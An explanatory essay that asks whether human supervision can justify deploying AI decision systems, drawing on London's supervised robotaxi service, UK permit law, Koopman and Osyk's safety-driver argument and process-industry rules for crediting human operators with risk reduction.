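# Can a human supervisor serve as the safety case for an AI decision system?

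## Two ways to justify putting an AI system into use

An AI decision system is software that chooses or recommends actions by learned or automated reasoning. Some of these systems drive cars, some suggest diagnoses to doctors, and developers hope that others will one day keep aircraft apart. Anyone who wants to put one into use owes the public a reason to think it will not hurt people too often. That reason is usually either that tests and analysis show the software itself behaves safely, or that a trained person watches the software, can overrule it and remains responsible for the outcome. British law allowed both approaches in 2026, and London's first robotaxi service relied on human supervision.

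That service began on 3 September 2026, when the ride-hailing company Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, started carrying paying passengers. Wayve (2026) calls the trips "supervised autonomous rides". A customer who orders an ordinary Uber may get an electric Ford driven by software, but can switch to a conventional car before it arrives. A person still sits behind the wheel and can grab it or tap the brakes if there is a problem, as the Associated Press reported in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026).

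Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, traced the driver's presence to the licence. Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs, and not as automated vehicles. Private hire rules require a licensed driver to occupy the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and keep legal responsibility for the whole journey, including when software is driving. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes a "triple-lock" in which the operator, driver and vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority. TfL judged that the modifications to the cars did not compromise passenger safety, according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026). But the licence does not depend on anyone showing that the software could drive unsupervised, and New Mobility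 News, in *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026), noted that it does not permit unsupervised driving.

The route without a driver opened on 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), acting for the transport secretary, can now grant permits for "automated passenger services". A permit can also cover a trial with a safety driver, so holding one does not mean a vehicle is approved to go driverless. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the national body that approves new types of vehicle, judges whether a vehicle can drive itself. The permit scheme does not assess this, according to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

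Separate guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), sets the standard the VCA applies, which reverses the private hire arrangement. An application is unsuitable if the car needs a safety driver to control or monitor it. The software must perform the entire driving task lawfully, with nobody watching, and at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, lists how the two agencies assess this: a pre-assessment of the organisation and its system, a review of the safety case, tests on real roads, on tracks and in simulation, and an on-site evaluation. TfL must also consent to any taxi-like service in London. If it doesn't answer within six weeks, it is treated as having consented, but if it refuses, the application ends.

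Popa reported that, as of 4 September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Popa also said the reason for having a driver in London was legal rather than technical. That is correct, but the driverless route requires evidence that the software can operate without the driver, so there is presumably a technical reason behind the legal one. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, listed "tech hiccups" among the causes of delay, along with infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall.

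Two months later, the cars still had drivers. TfL said on 28 September that it had cleared the modifications for trials of up to 15 cars. On 1 November, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the rides as supervised private hire trips with a licensed driver responsible for each vehicle. Competitors were no further along. The American company Waymo was testing in London without passengers when Uber and Wayve launched, according to *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026). Freenow by Lyft and the Chinese firm Baidu had been testing in Brent since July with safety operators on board. They expect public rides in 2027 and have not said whether those will be driverless.

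Local politicians are in no hurry either. In August the chair of the London Assembly's Transport Committee did not expect TfL to consent to full autonomy yet. The committee's October report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), found that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent but had given no date. On 3 December the Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to study a model led by public transport, in *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026).

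### The parts of a safety case

The driverless route depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* has a version for cars, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system meets its requirements and is free from unreasonable risk. Engineers commonly divide a safety case into claim, argument and evidence. The claim is the conclusion the reader should accept. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument shows a regulator why that evidence supports the claim.

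A toy example for a driverless taxi:

- **Claim:** On the listed streets, except in snow, this car is at least as safe as one with a competent and careful driver.
- **Argument:** The engineers have identified the ways the car could hurt someone, and for each of them the software avoids the harm often enough to keep the total risk below that driver's.
- **Evidence:** The list of hazards, the results of simulator, track and road tests, and the record of collisions and near misses.

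A real safety case splits the top claim into many smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

The same claim needs a different argument when there is a supervisor in the driver's seat. The argument is then that the software will sometimes do something dangerous, and that the driver will notice and correct it in time. Evidence for this has to be about the driver, such as how often people in that seat catch a fault, how quickly they do so, and whether they still catch it in the fifth hour of a shift in which nothing has happened. A private hire licence doesn't provide this evidence. It shows that the holder may carry passengers, but holding one's hands near a wheel that software is turning is a different job from driving. An inspection of the car doesn't provide the evidence either.

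The claim that "a competent person is watching" also conflates the power to prevent harm with the duty to answer for it afterwards, both of which the London licence gives to the same person. Making a driver legally responsible determines who answers for a crash and may make the driver more careful, but it does not by itself give the driver more time to brake. A safety case is about the probability of a crash, so only the driver's ability to prevent one counts towards it.

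A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a cyclist riding alongside a car that is about to turn left. A dangerous failure is an action or omission by the AI system that leads to harm unless somebody or something intervenes, such as failing to register the cyclist and beginning the turn. The supervisor is the trained person who watches the system, can override it and is responsible for safe operation. Many software errors are not dangerous failures; a car that hesitates at an empty junction only delays its passenger. But hesitating in front of a fast-moving lorry can be dangerous, so designing a car to stop when in doubt does not rule out dangerous failures. The London Assembly's committee heard evidence of hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres causing risk.

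Operating conditions, the fourth term, are the places, times, weather, patients or traffic for which the system is approved. For cars, British officials use the engineering term "operational design domain". They expect early driverless approvals to cover only a list of streets or a single town, perhaps excluding snow. The supervised service started with a much wider area, taking riders anywhere in London except the airports. This makes sense if the human can drive everywhere, but wherever the software is weak, the safety of the ride depends almost entirely on the supervisor.

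Safety evidence applies to the conditions in which it was gathered. The operators' safety claims draw on studies in American cities, and the committee was unconvinced that the findings would apply to London's road network. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, had advised it in June that nobody can simply assume technology tested elsewhere is ready for London, a point he repeated in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*. This applies to supervisors as much as to software, since a driver's record of catching errors on wide, quiet roads would be weak evidence of how well that driver would catch them in Soho on a Friday night.

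### Three jobs that go by the name of supervision

People use the term "human oversight" for arrangements that have little in common. The most useful question about any of them is what happens if the human does nothing.

When a human must approve each decision, the system's suggestions have no effect until the human agrees. A diagnostic program suggests a treatment, and the patient receives it only if a doctor approves. An air traffic controller might have to accept an instruction before it goes to an aircraft. If the human does nothing, bad suggestions are blocked, but so are good ones, and a patient can die because a treatment never started. Decisions must also be few and slow enough for a person to consider, so this arrangement can't work for every movement of a steering wheel.

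When a human supervises with a power of veto, the machine's action goes ahead unless the human stops it. The London driver, for example, has to intervene physically and in time, or the car goes where the software steers it. A distracted supervisor looks the same from outside as a satisfied one, because both leave the controls alone.

A person on call does not watch the system until a request comes. The driverless route still has people in this role. The operator must be able to detect and respond to problems during a journey, and staff may assist the software remotely, but the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* limits that remote help to advice. Calling on a person only when needed saves a great deal of labour, but somebody or something has to recognise the need. If the software misreads a scene and detects no problem, no request goes out, and the person on call has no chance to disagree.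 Separate alarms can catch some of these cases.

For cars, the engineering body SAE International has a standard scale that captures part of this. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, of which three matter here:

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch constantly and correct errors, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Drives and monitors the road in certain conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
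| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and brings itself to a safe state if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |

A level of driving automation describes how the work is divided between the system and the driver, so a badly made level 4 system would still be level 4. The driver's duties also do not depend on how much the software is designed to do. Wayve designs its vehicles to operate autonomously, but its London drivers have the duties of level 2, which means they must watch all the time and expect no warning.

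According to a London City Hall document, the UK transport department has stopped using the SAE levels and now uses the term "user-in-charge", which the Law Commission introduced for a responsible person in the driving seat of a vehicle that can drive itself. The pilot period has a simpler legal test, under which a vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it and no individual needs to monitor it. The taxis that September headlines called self-driving do not meet that test. *Automated passenger service permits* draws the same conclusion about trials generally, because the driver keeps the same responsibility as any other driver. In *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the Vehicle Certification Agency uses "trialling" only for operation with a safety driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control, and "piloting" only for operation without one.

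### Whole case, part of it, or stopgap

For a given system, use and set of operating conditions, can a supervisor be the whole safety case, part of it, or only a temporary substitute for evidence about the system?

If the safety case rests entirely on supervision, any software could go on the road with a good enough supervisor, and nobody would need to know how often the software fails. Society already accepts something close to this in driving lessons. A learner on a first lesson has shown no ability to drive, and the lesson is tolerable mostly because the instructor has a second brake pedal. It is less clear whether the comparison holds for software. Learners make frequent, obvious mistakes at low speed, and the instructor expects them, whereas a system that drives well for weeks and then fails is much harder to supervise.

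If supervision is part of the safety case, developers need evidence to estimate how often the software fails dangerously and how often the supervisor would miss those failures. They also need to know whether the two tend to fail at the same time. If they do, the supervisor adds much less protection than their average record suggests. For example, low winter sun can blind a camera and a driver at the same moment.

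The London service looks most like the temporary substitute. Uber and Wayve eventually want to remove the driver, which requires a separate approval. Uber's head of autonomous mobility told the Associated Press that this process was "still playing out". Khastgir welcomed the supervised rides because he thinks their immediate value lies in the safety evidence they can generate. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, on two conditions. The supervisor has to keep passengers and everyone else on the road safe in the meantime, so evidence that the driver can do this is needed before the evidence about the software is complete. Someone also has to decide beforehand which results would justify removing the driver and which would justify taking the cars off the road.

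## The argument for relying on a supervisor, and its arithmetic

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually rely on a safety driver to catch the software's mistakes. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a company would have to show before anyone should accept that arrangement as safe. Phil Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes widely about the safety of automated cars. A credible safety case, on their account, makes three claims:

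1. The supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor manages the failure adequately.
3. The software's failures follow a pattern that a human can supervise.

In the earlier example, the car fails to register a cyclist and begins a left turn. Claim 1 holds if the driver is watching that side and gets a foot to the brake before the car reaches the bicycle. Claim 2 holds if the driver then brakes rather than, say, swerving into oncoming traffic. Claim 3 is about the car, which must begin the turn slowly enough for a person to see what is happening, and must make such errors often enough that the driver still expects them.

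An earlier version of the argument had no such requirement. Koopman (2018), in *Ensuring The Safety of On-Road Self-Driving Car Testing*, asked companies to show that the safety driver pays adequate attention, that the driver has time to react, and that disengaging the software works when something goes wrong. Disengagement is easy to forget, but an attentive driver with perfect judgement is no use if the software keeps control after the driver hits the brake. The requirement about the pattern of failures came a year later, and it is the hardest of the three claims to establish.

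### Two rates multiplied, plus the supervisor's own mistakes

Koopman and Osyk treat the human and the car as one combined system. Its failures include the product of two rates: how often the software fails, and how often the supervisor doesn't put the failure right. Supervisors can also do damage of their own, so the full sum has a second term:

> harm rate = dangerous failure rate × miss rate + harm caused by needless or wrong interventions

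The dangerous failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour, per mile or per patient. The miss rate is the probability that the supervisor fails to prevent harm, given that a dangerous failure has occurred. A miss counts the same whether a driver was looking at a phone, misread the scene or braked half a second late.

A person's general record of spotting hazards is the wrong number to use for the miss rate, which covers only the hazards the AI has missed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper about measuring people and AI assistants jointly, gives the example of a researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss the same hazard 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), and the human misses 20% of the hazards the assistant missed. If the human misses only hazards that the assistant also misses, both miss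 20% of all hazards, and the human misses two thirds of the assistant's failures (0.20 / 0.30). Engineers call a safeguard independent if it does not fail for the same reason as the thing it guards against. Here the lack of independence more than triples the miss rate, even though the human finds 80% of all hazards in both cases.

The second term covers harm that would not have happened if the supervisor had left the controls alone. For example, a driver brakes hard for a shadow and the van behind hits the car, or the driver takes the wheel while the software is already steering correctly around an obstacle. Harm from a botched response to a real failure already counts as a miss, so it doesn't belong in this term. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, cars frequently brake hard and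 get hit from behind. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight in general, requires oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

People tend to leave the second term out, and for bad software this is mostly harmless. For good software it isn't. A supervisor is worth having only if the harm prevented is greater than the harm caused, which is to say only if

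> dangerous failure rate × (1 − miss rate) > harm caused by interventions

The left side shrinks as the software improves, but the right side may not. So once the software is good enough, a supervisor who intervenes too readily makes the ride more dangerous.

### Why the miss rate depends on the failure rate

Koopman and Osyk argue that a supervisor's ability varies with the software's failure rate. As the software matures and fails less often, the supervisor finds it harder to keep the car safe. A company therefore cannot measure the driver once, improve the software for years, and expect the harm rate to fall in proportion.

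Attention fades partly because drivers stop expecting the car to fail. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one, or will turn the feature off. If the car has stopped at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it runs the thousandth. Drivers also learn what to expect in each situation, so someone may watch closely at motorway exits, where the car often makes mistakes, and pay no attention at traffic lights, where it never has. People who rarely have to intervene also get out of practice. Psychologists have studied for decades why attention fades in this kind of work, but the arithmetic depends only on the fact that it fades.

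The other reason has nothing to do with psychology. The miss rate is an average over different kinds of failure, and developers don't remove all kinds equally. Write f₁ for how often one kind occurs and m₁ for how often the supervisor misses it, f₂ and m₂ for another kind, and so on. The product in the formula is then shorthand for

> f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + f₃m₃ + …

Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 hours. Nine are slow drifts out of the lane, which drivers always catch. One is a violent swerve, which drivers miss nine times out of ten. On average, drivers miss 0.9 of the 10 errors, or 9%. If the developers then eliminate the drifts, the dangerous failure rate falls by a factor of ten, but the miss rate rises to 90%, and as many people get hurt as before. An analyst who multiplied the new failure rate by the old miss rate would wrongly report a tenfold improvement in safety.

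Terrosi and colleagues tested for this effect with a machine in the supervisor's place. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved copies at successive stages of training. A separate monitor, using a laser sensor the network lacked, could trigger emergency braking. The researchers let each copy drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same trips with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before each crash, and counted how many crashes it prevented. Further training could make the monitor less effective. A round of training could even make the network safer on its own but the car less safe overall, because the network caused fewer crashes that the monitor could prevent but more that it couldn't.

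The simulation was primitive and the network was still a poor driver, so the result shows only that the effect is possible, not how common it is. But because the monitor was a computer program, boredom can't explain the effect. A human supervisor faces the same change in the mix of failures and also gets bored.

### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk divide the path from hopeless software to excellent software into five regions.

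1. **The car fails dangerously every few seconds.** The supervisor should stop the test and send the car back to its developers. Nobody should have it on a public road in the first place.
2. **The car fails fairly often but works most of the time.** The supervisor expects trouble within seconds or minutes and stays attentive. The main risks are a clumsy response and, eventually, fatigue.
3. **The car fails infrequently.** The supervisor loses focus and responds late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to hurt people.
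4. **The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures.** Even a fairly disengaged person can cope if the warning comes early enough. Level 3 cars, in which the human takes over on request, belong here if they work as intended.
5. **The car essentially never fails.** The supervisor is there in case that belief is mistaken. It is hard to say how anyone would evaluate a person whose task is never expected to arise.

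Region 3 is the "valley of degraded supervision". Ordinary cruise control is closer to region 2. The driver has to adjust it every few miles, and *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a blog post that defends the use of safety drivers, observes that people therefore stay alert and rarely fail to brake when traffic slows ahead.

Koopman and Osyk illustrated the valley with hypothetical curves, one for a car that is relatively easy to supervise and one for a car that is harder. They converted both into overall safety using made-up performance data, and the harder car passes through a stretch in which it is less safe than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a regulator can't use the curves to work out where the valley begins for a particular car, how deep it is, or whether a well-run operation would notice it at all. *Classification of Safety Driver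 Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the same formula, reports that attention fell as drivers got used to the technology. But the study had seven people driving 25 laps in Sydney, and it recorded where their heads were pointing rather than whether they missed failures.

An example with invented numbers shows how the valley can arise. It ignores harm from needless interventions.

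| Dangerous failures | Share missed | Harm rate | In a million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1% | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1,000 failures, 10 harms |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 20% | 1 per 50,000 hours | 100 failures, 20 harms |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 50% | 1 per 2,000,000 hours | 1 failure, 0.5 harms on average |

In this example, improving the software from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per 10,000 doubles the number of people hurt, because the failure rate falls by a factor of 10 while the supervisor's miss rate rises by a factor of 20. Better software reduces harm only if the miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls. If the supervisor had still caught 90% of failures, the number of people hurt would have stayed the same.

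The valley must end, because a supervisor can't miss more than 100% of failures. Once the software fails less than once per 100,000 hours, the car is safer than it was at the start even if the supervisor misses every failure. But reaching that point takes a hundredfold improvement in the software, and until then the operator needs evidence that the supervisor is catching enough failures. Koopman and Osyk therefore warn against the natural response of relaxing supervision as the software improves. They expect that operators will have to tighten it and revisit the safety argument as a car moves from region 2 to region 3.

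The invented numbers probably overstate how well supervisors perform. A full-time driver works about 1,700 hours a year. If the software fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, that driver sees fewer than two dangerous failures a year, whereas people in region 2 stay attentive because they see a failure every few minutes. A 1% miss rate is believable at that rate of failure only if the car also makes many lesser errors, such as clumsy braking, that keep the driver alert. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the driver sees one about every six years. At one per million hours, most drivers will retire without seeing any, and a supervisor who causes a crash by braking needlessly more than once in two million hours does more harm than good.

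### How to demonstrate a miss rate

An operator who claims a miss rate of 1% should be able to prove it. The obvious method is to stage failures on a test track or in a simulator. Engineers make the car do something dangerous at a moment the driver can't predict, and record whether the driver prevents the harm. Preventing it every time doesn't show that the miss rate is zero, since a driver who misses one failure in fifty will often get through ten trials without a mistake.

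Let p be the true miss rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The higher the true miss rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and the upper limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

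Medicine has used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it, under regulatory requirements, to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

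For a supervisor, the rule means that supporting a claimed miss rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, while supporting a claim of 20% takes about 15. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to roughly 1.6%, and the operator would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 10 of the 300 took place in heavy rain, the clean record shows only that the miss rate in heavy rain is below about 26%. Popov (2026) points out in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that a single accident rate for the cars themselves hides differences between operating conditions, and that the predicted rate can get worse without any accident if a car starts to spend more time in conditions that testers rarely covered. To claim a miss rate below 1% separately for night, rain and each main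 kind of failure, an operator needs 300 clean trials for each.

Making the trials realistic is harder than running enough of them, because the rarity of failures is part of what makes the supervisor's job difficult. Engineers who stage a failure every hour can finish 300 trials in 300 hours. But a driver who faces a failure every hour will stay alert, so the result describes a supervisor in region 2. To test someone whose car fails once per 1,000 hours, the engineers would have to leave about 1,000 hours between failures, so 300 trials would take about 300,000 hours of supervision.

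Testing for harm directly, without the formula, would take exactly as long. The rule of three works for hours as well as for trials, so 300,000 hours without a harm would show that the harm rate is below 1 per 100,000 hours, which is the figure the operator hoped to reach by multiplying. The two methods always take the same time. Showing a miss rate of m takes 3/m trials, and at a failure rate of f each trial takes 1/f hours, so the total is 3/(f × m) hours, which is also the time needed to show a harm rate of f × m.

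Multiplying two rates is attractive because measuring each one separately takes much less testing than measuring accidents. Terrosi and colleagues describe this plan for automatic monitors and call it "illusory", because the monitor's success depends on the software it watches. For human supervisors, the reduction in testing comes entirely from staging failures more often than they really happen, which is legitimate only if their frequency doesn't affect how the driver responds. Koopman and Osyk argue that it does. An operator might instead surprise each driver once, after weeks of quiet shifts, and pool the results, but this still takes about 300 drivers.

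Multiplying the two limits errs on the side of caution in one respect. Suppose the software had no dangerous failure in 3,000 hours and the supervisors missed none of 300 staged failures. The limits are 1 per 1,000 hours and 1%, and their product is 1 harm per 100,000 hours. If the true harm rate were that high, the chance of getting both clean records would be at most about 1 in 400, so the figure deserves considerably more than 95% confidence. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. This caution protects only against luck, so it doesn't help if the staged failures were easier to catch than the real ones.

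### What the argument proves, and its weakest premise

If all three claims hold, and the operator has also counted the harm from needless interventions, the argument proves that this car with this kind of supervisor hurts people no more often than a stated rate. This can justify putting mediocre software on a public road, because the argument doesn't require the software to be safe on its own. For the same reason, it proves nothing about what would happen without the supervisor. In 2018, when a critic objected to road testing, Koopman insisted that the argument was about making the testing safe, not about whether the testing would prove the vehicle safe. The conclusion is also no longer proven once the software changes, because an update can alter the failures the supervisor has to catch.

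An operator can strengthen the first two claims by using cameras to check where the driver is looking, shortening shifts, and including emergency braking in training. But Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, considers drivers who serve as the last line of defence harder to assess than machines, and expects their effectiveness to decline over time. Engineering standards also limit how much risk reduction an analysis may attribute to a person. Still, an operator with a list of known failures can find out, at some expense, whether drivers catch them.

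The third claim is the weakest because it requires that list. There are some failures no supervisor can correct. Koopman gives the examples of a sudden swerve or burst of acceleration that is over before an ordinary driver can compensate, and he classes these as design defects for which nobody should blame the human. Better training won't help with them, and engineers can only stage the failures they have thought of. To show that the software's failures are slow enough, visible enough and frequent enough for a person to handle, the operator needs evidence of how the software fails, including in ways that haven't happened yet, and the supervisor was supposed to make that evidence unnecessary.

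## How much risk reduction a human may be counted for

Chemical companies, carmakers and nuclear operators relied on people to catch dangerous faults long before anyone proposed human supervision of AI. Their engineers had to decide how much risk reduction a safety analysis may attribute to a person, and they usually allow little. They call this amount credit, whether the safeguard is human or mechanical. A person who prevents nine out of ten accidents has a miss rate of 10% and should be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10.

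### A factor of ten for answering an alarm

Imagine workers filling a storage tank with petrol. If the control system fails to stop the flow, the tank overflows and the vapour may explode. Process engineers often estimate the chance of this with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They start from how often the initial fault occurs and multiply by the probability that each remaining safeguard fails:

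> accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Suppose the control system fails once in 10 years, the operator mishandles one high-level alarm in 10, and an automatic shut-off valve sticks once in 100 attempts. The tank then overflows about once in 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 years. If the company's target is once in 100,000 years, it needs to add a layer or improve an existing one. If a human is the only layer, the accident rate is the system's failure rate multiplied by the human's miss rate, as it is for a supervised car.

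Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors, in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, that an alarm an operator has to answer can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. If a company claims more, HSE treats the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic emergency shutdowns. The standard for such systems, BS EN 61511, allows an operator to be part of one, so a company can claim more than 10 if it meets stricter requirements. Even for a claim of 10 or less, the alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one.

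The factor covers the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve. Since the equipment also fails sometimes, an operator who misses exactly one alarm in ten is not quite good enough for the full credit.

*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, two engineers at Dow Chemical, describes a tool that lets a safety team check in about 15 minutes whether an operator deserves one credit, which the paper uses to mean a failure probability of 0.1. The team lists what the operator must do, how much time the situation allows, and how long deciding and acting will take. It then adjusts for conditions that make mistakes more or less likely. The tool can indicate that more than one credit might be possible, but assessing two credits (a failure probability of 0.01) is beyond its scope.

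All of these credits are for answering an alarm. Somebody has already worked out which condition is dangerous, installed a sensor that detects it and written down what the operator should do. When the software in a supervised taxi misreads a junction, the driver has none of this help and must notice the problem, work out what it is and correct it within seconds. The driver does at least watch the road all the time, whereas a plant operator with forty other instruments doesn't watch one tank constantly. But it would be odd to start by assuming that the driver deserves credit for reducing risk by more than a factor of 10.

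### No credit without independence

Multiplying the layers is legitimate only if they are independent of each other and of the initial fault. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes how HSE applies this to people. Chambers is an engineer at the regulator's laboratory who helped assess the LOPA studies of British fuel depots. In each of three situations, HSE would not accept a claim for credit:

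- The operator acts through a valve or other device that belongs to another layer.
- The operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the shared sensor matters. An operator responds correctly to nine alarms out of ten. The alarm takes its reading from the level gauge, and half of all overfills happen because that gauge has stuck. In those cases no alarm sounds and the operator does nothing. The operator prevents 90% of the other half, or 45% of all overfills, so the credit for risk reduction is 1.8 instead of 10. Training the operator to respond correctly to every alarm would raise it only to 2.

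HSE could in principle reduce the credit in such cases, but it gives none. This blunt rule leaves some real protection uncounted. However, it means nobody has to estimate how often the gauge will be at fault, which people tend to get wrong in their own favour.

A related problem is that an operator who runs the process may cause the same fault they are supposed to catch. The industry's guidance therefore defines the control system to include the people who operate it, and allows that whole system a credit of less than 10 as a layer of protection. An operator's cross-check counts separately only if it is independent of the control system, leaves records that an auditor can inspect, and covers detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and doing it. Chambers found that companies often considered only detection.

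In December 2005 a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London overflowed and the vapour exploded. According to Chambers, operators had been responsible both for controlling the filling and for the measures meant to reduce its risk. They worked out how much room a tank had, lined up the right one, watched it fill and ended the transfer. They also made the regular level checks and answered the alarms. After the accident they kept all these jobs, but the industry added a final electromechanical layer of protection.

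The three situations apply fairly directly to AI. A driver looking through the windscreen has a source of information that the software doesn't control. A doctor who sees only the parts of a scan that the AI has highlighted has no such source, and neither does an air traffic controller whose screen shows the same faulty radar track that caused the software's error. A takeover request from the driving software is no more independent than the alarm on a stuck gauge. A brake pedal that works only when the software releases control is part of the layer that has just failed. A person watching several vehicles has other demands on their time by design.

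### Where the number for a person comes from

Human reliability analysis is the discipline of estimating how often people make particular errors. HSE prefers it to begin with a task analysis, which describes step by step what a person has to see, decide and do. The analyst can then use a method such as HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. HEART supplies a basic error rate for the type of task, which the analyst multiplies to account for conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as a shortage of time. The resulting human error probability goes into the LOPA where a machine's failure probability would go.

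The two numbers are less alike than they look. For a safety device that can break without anyone noticing, engineers use

> average probability of failure = undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

If a sensor breaks once in 20 years and technicians test it every year, a break goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The probability that the sensor is broken when needed is therefore 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5%. The company can halve that probability by testing twice as often.

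The human error probability does not include a test interval. Chambers asks how anyone would establish that an operator still performs as well as the original estimate assumed, but does not answer the question. This problem is worse for someone supervising an AI system than for a control room operator, because the supervisor's miss rate can change whenever the software does.

Chambers also lists the mistakes engineers made when producing these numbers. They rarely did the task analysis. They took error rates from published sources without considering what had caused the errors, or from situations unlike the one they were assessing. They assessed the operator but not the equipment the operator used. Some worked entirely from their desks, without finding out how people on site did the job. HSE warns in its guidance that HEART needs to be applied by experts and is subject to user error.

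Chambers lists data sources ranging from the historical record of the same process at the same site, to records from similar processes elsewhere, to predictions from methods like HEART and unsupported published figures. Even a site's own record may not be enough, and a company starting a new supervised AI service doesn't have one, so it begins with weaker sources. Chambers adds that working on the number can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the error or limit its damage, which would often be a better use of their time.

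### What a factor of ten leaves for the AI to do

Suppose the target for an AI system is no more than one harm per 10 million hours of operation. The table shows how reliable the AI has to be, depending on how much risk reduction the human is counted for. It ignores harm from needless interventions.

| Credit for the supervisor | Miss rate | Dangerous failures the AI may have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 per 10 million hours |
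| 2 | 50% | 1 per 5 million hours |
| 10 | 10% | 1 per million hours |
| 100 | 1% | 1 per 100,000 hours |

The target is one harm per ten million hours. If the supervisor is counted as reducing risk by a factor of 10, the process industry's usual maximum, the AI itself can fail dangerously at most once per million hours. An AI system that fails dangerously every 1,000 hours would need a supervisor who reduces risk by a factor of 10,000, which is more than any industry discussed here would count for a human.

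The supervisor still reduces the testing needed to support the claim about the AI. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, instead of 30 million. But 3 million hours is nearly 1,800 years of full-time driving, and most of the evidence in such a safety case is about the software. The reduction also depends on the supervisor catching nine failures out of ten when failures are a million hours apart. Plant operators, by contrast, can practise on alarms that sound more often than that.

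### Cars: the driver's ability sets the engineering standard

Car engineers count on the driver in a different way. Their main standard for dangerous malfunctions in electronics, ISO 26262, has no multiplication by a human failure probability. An analyst instead rates each hazard on three scales, and the combination determines how rigorously the manufacturer must engineer the function that could cause it. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the American road safety regulator, reproduce the scales:

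- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive, or fatal ones.
- **Exposure** runs from E0, incredible, to E4, high probability. It measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

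Those people are usually the driver, but they can include passengers and others near the vehicle. The controllability classes have approximate thresholds:

| Class | Description | Drivers or others who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

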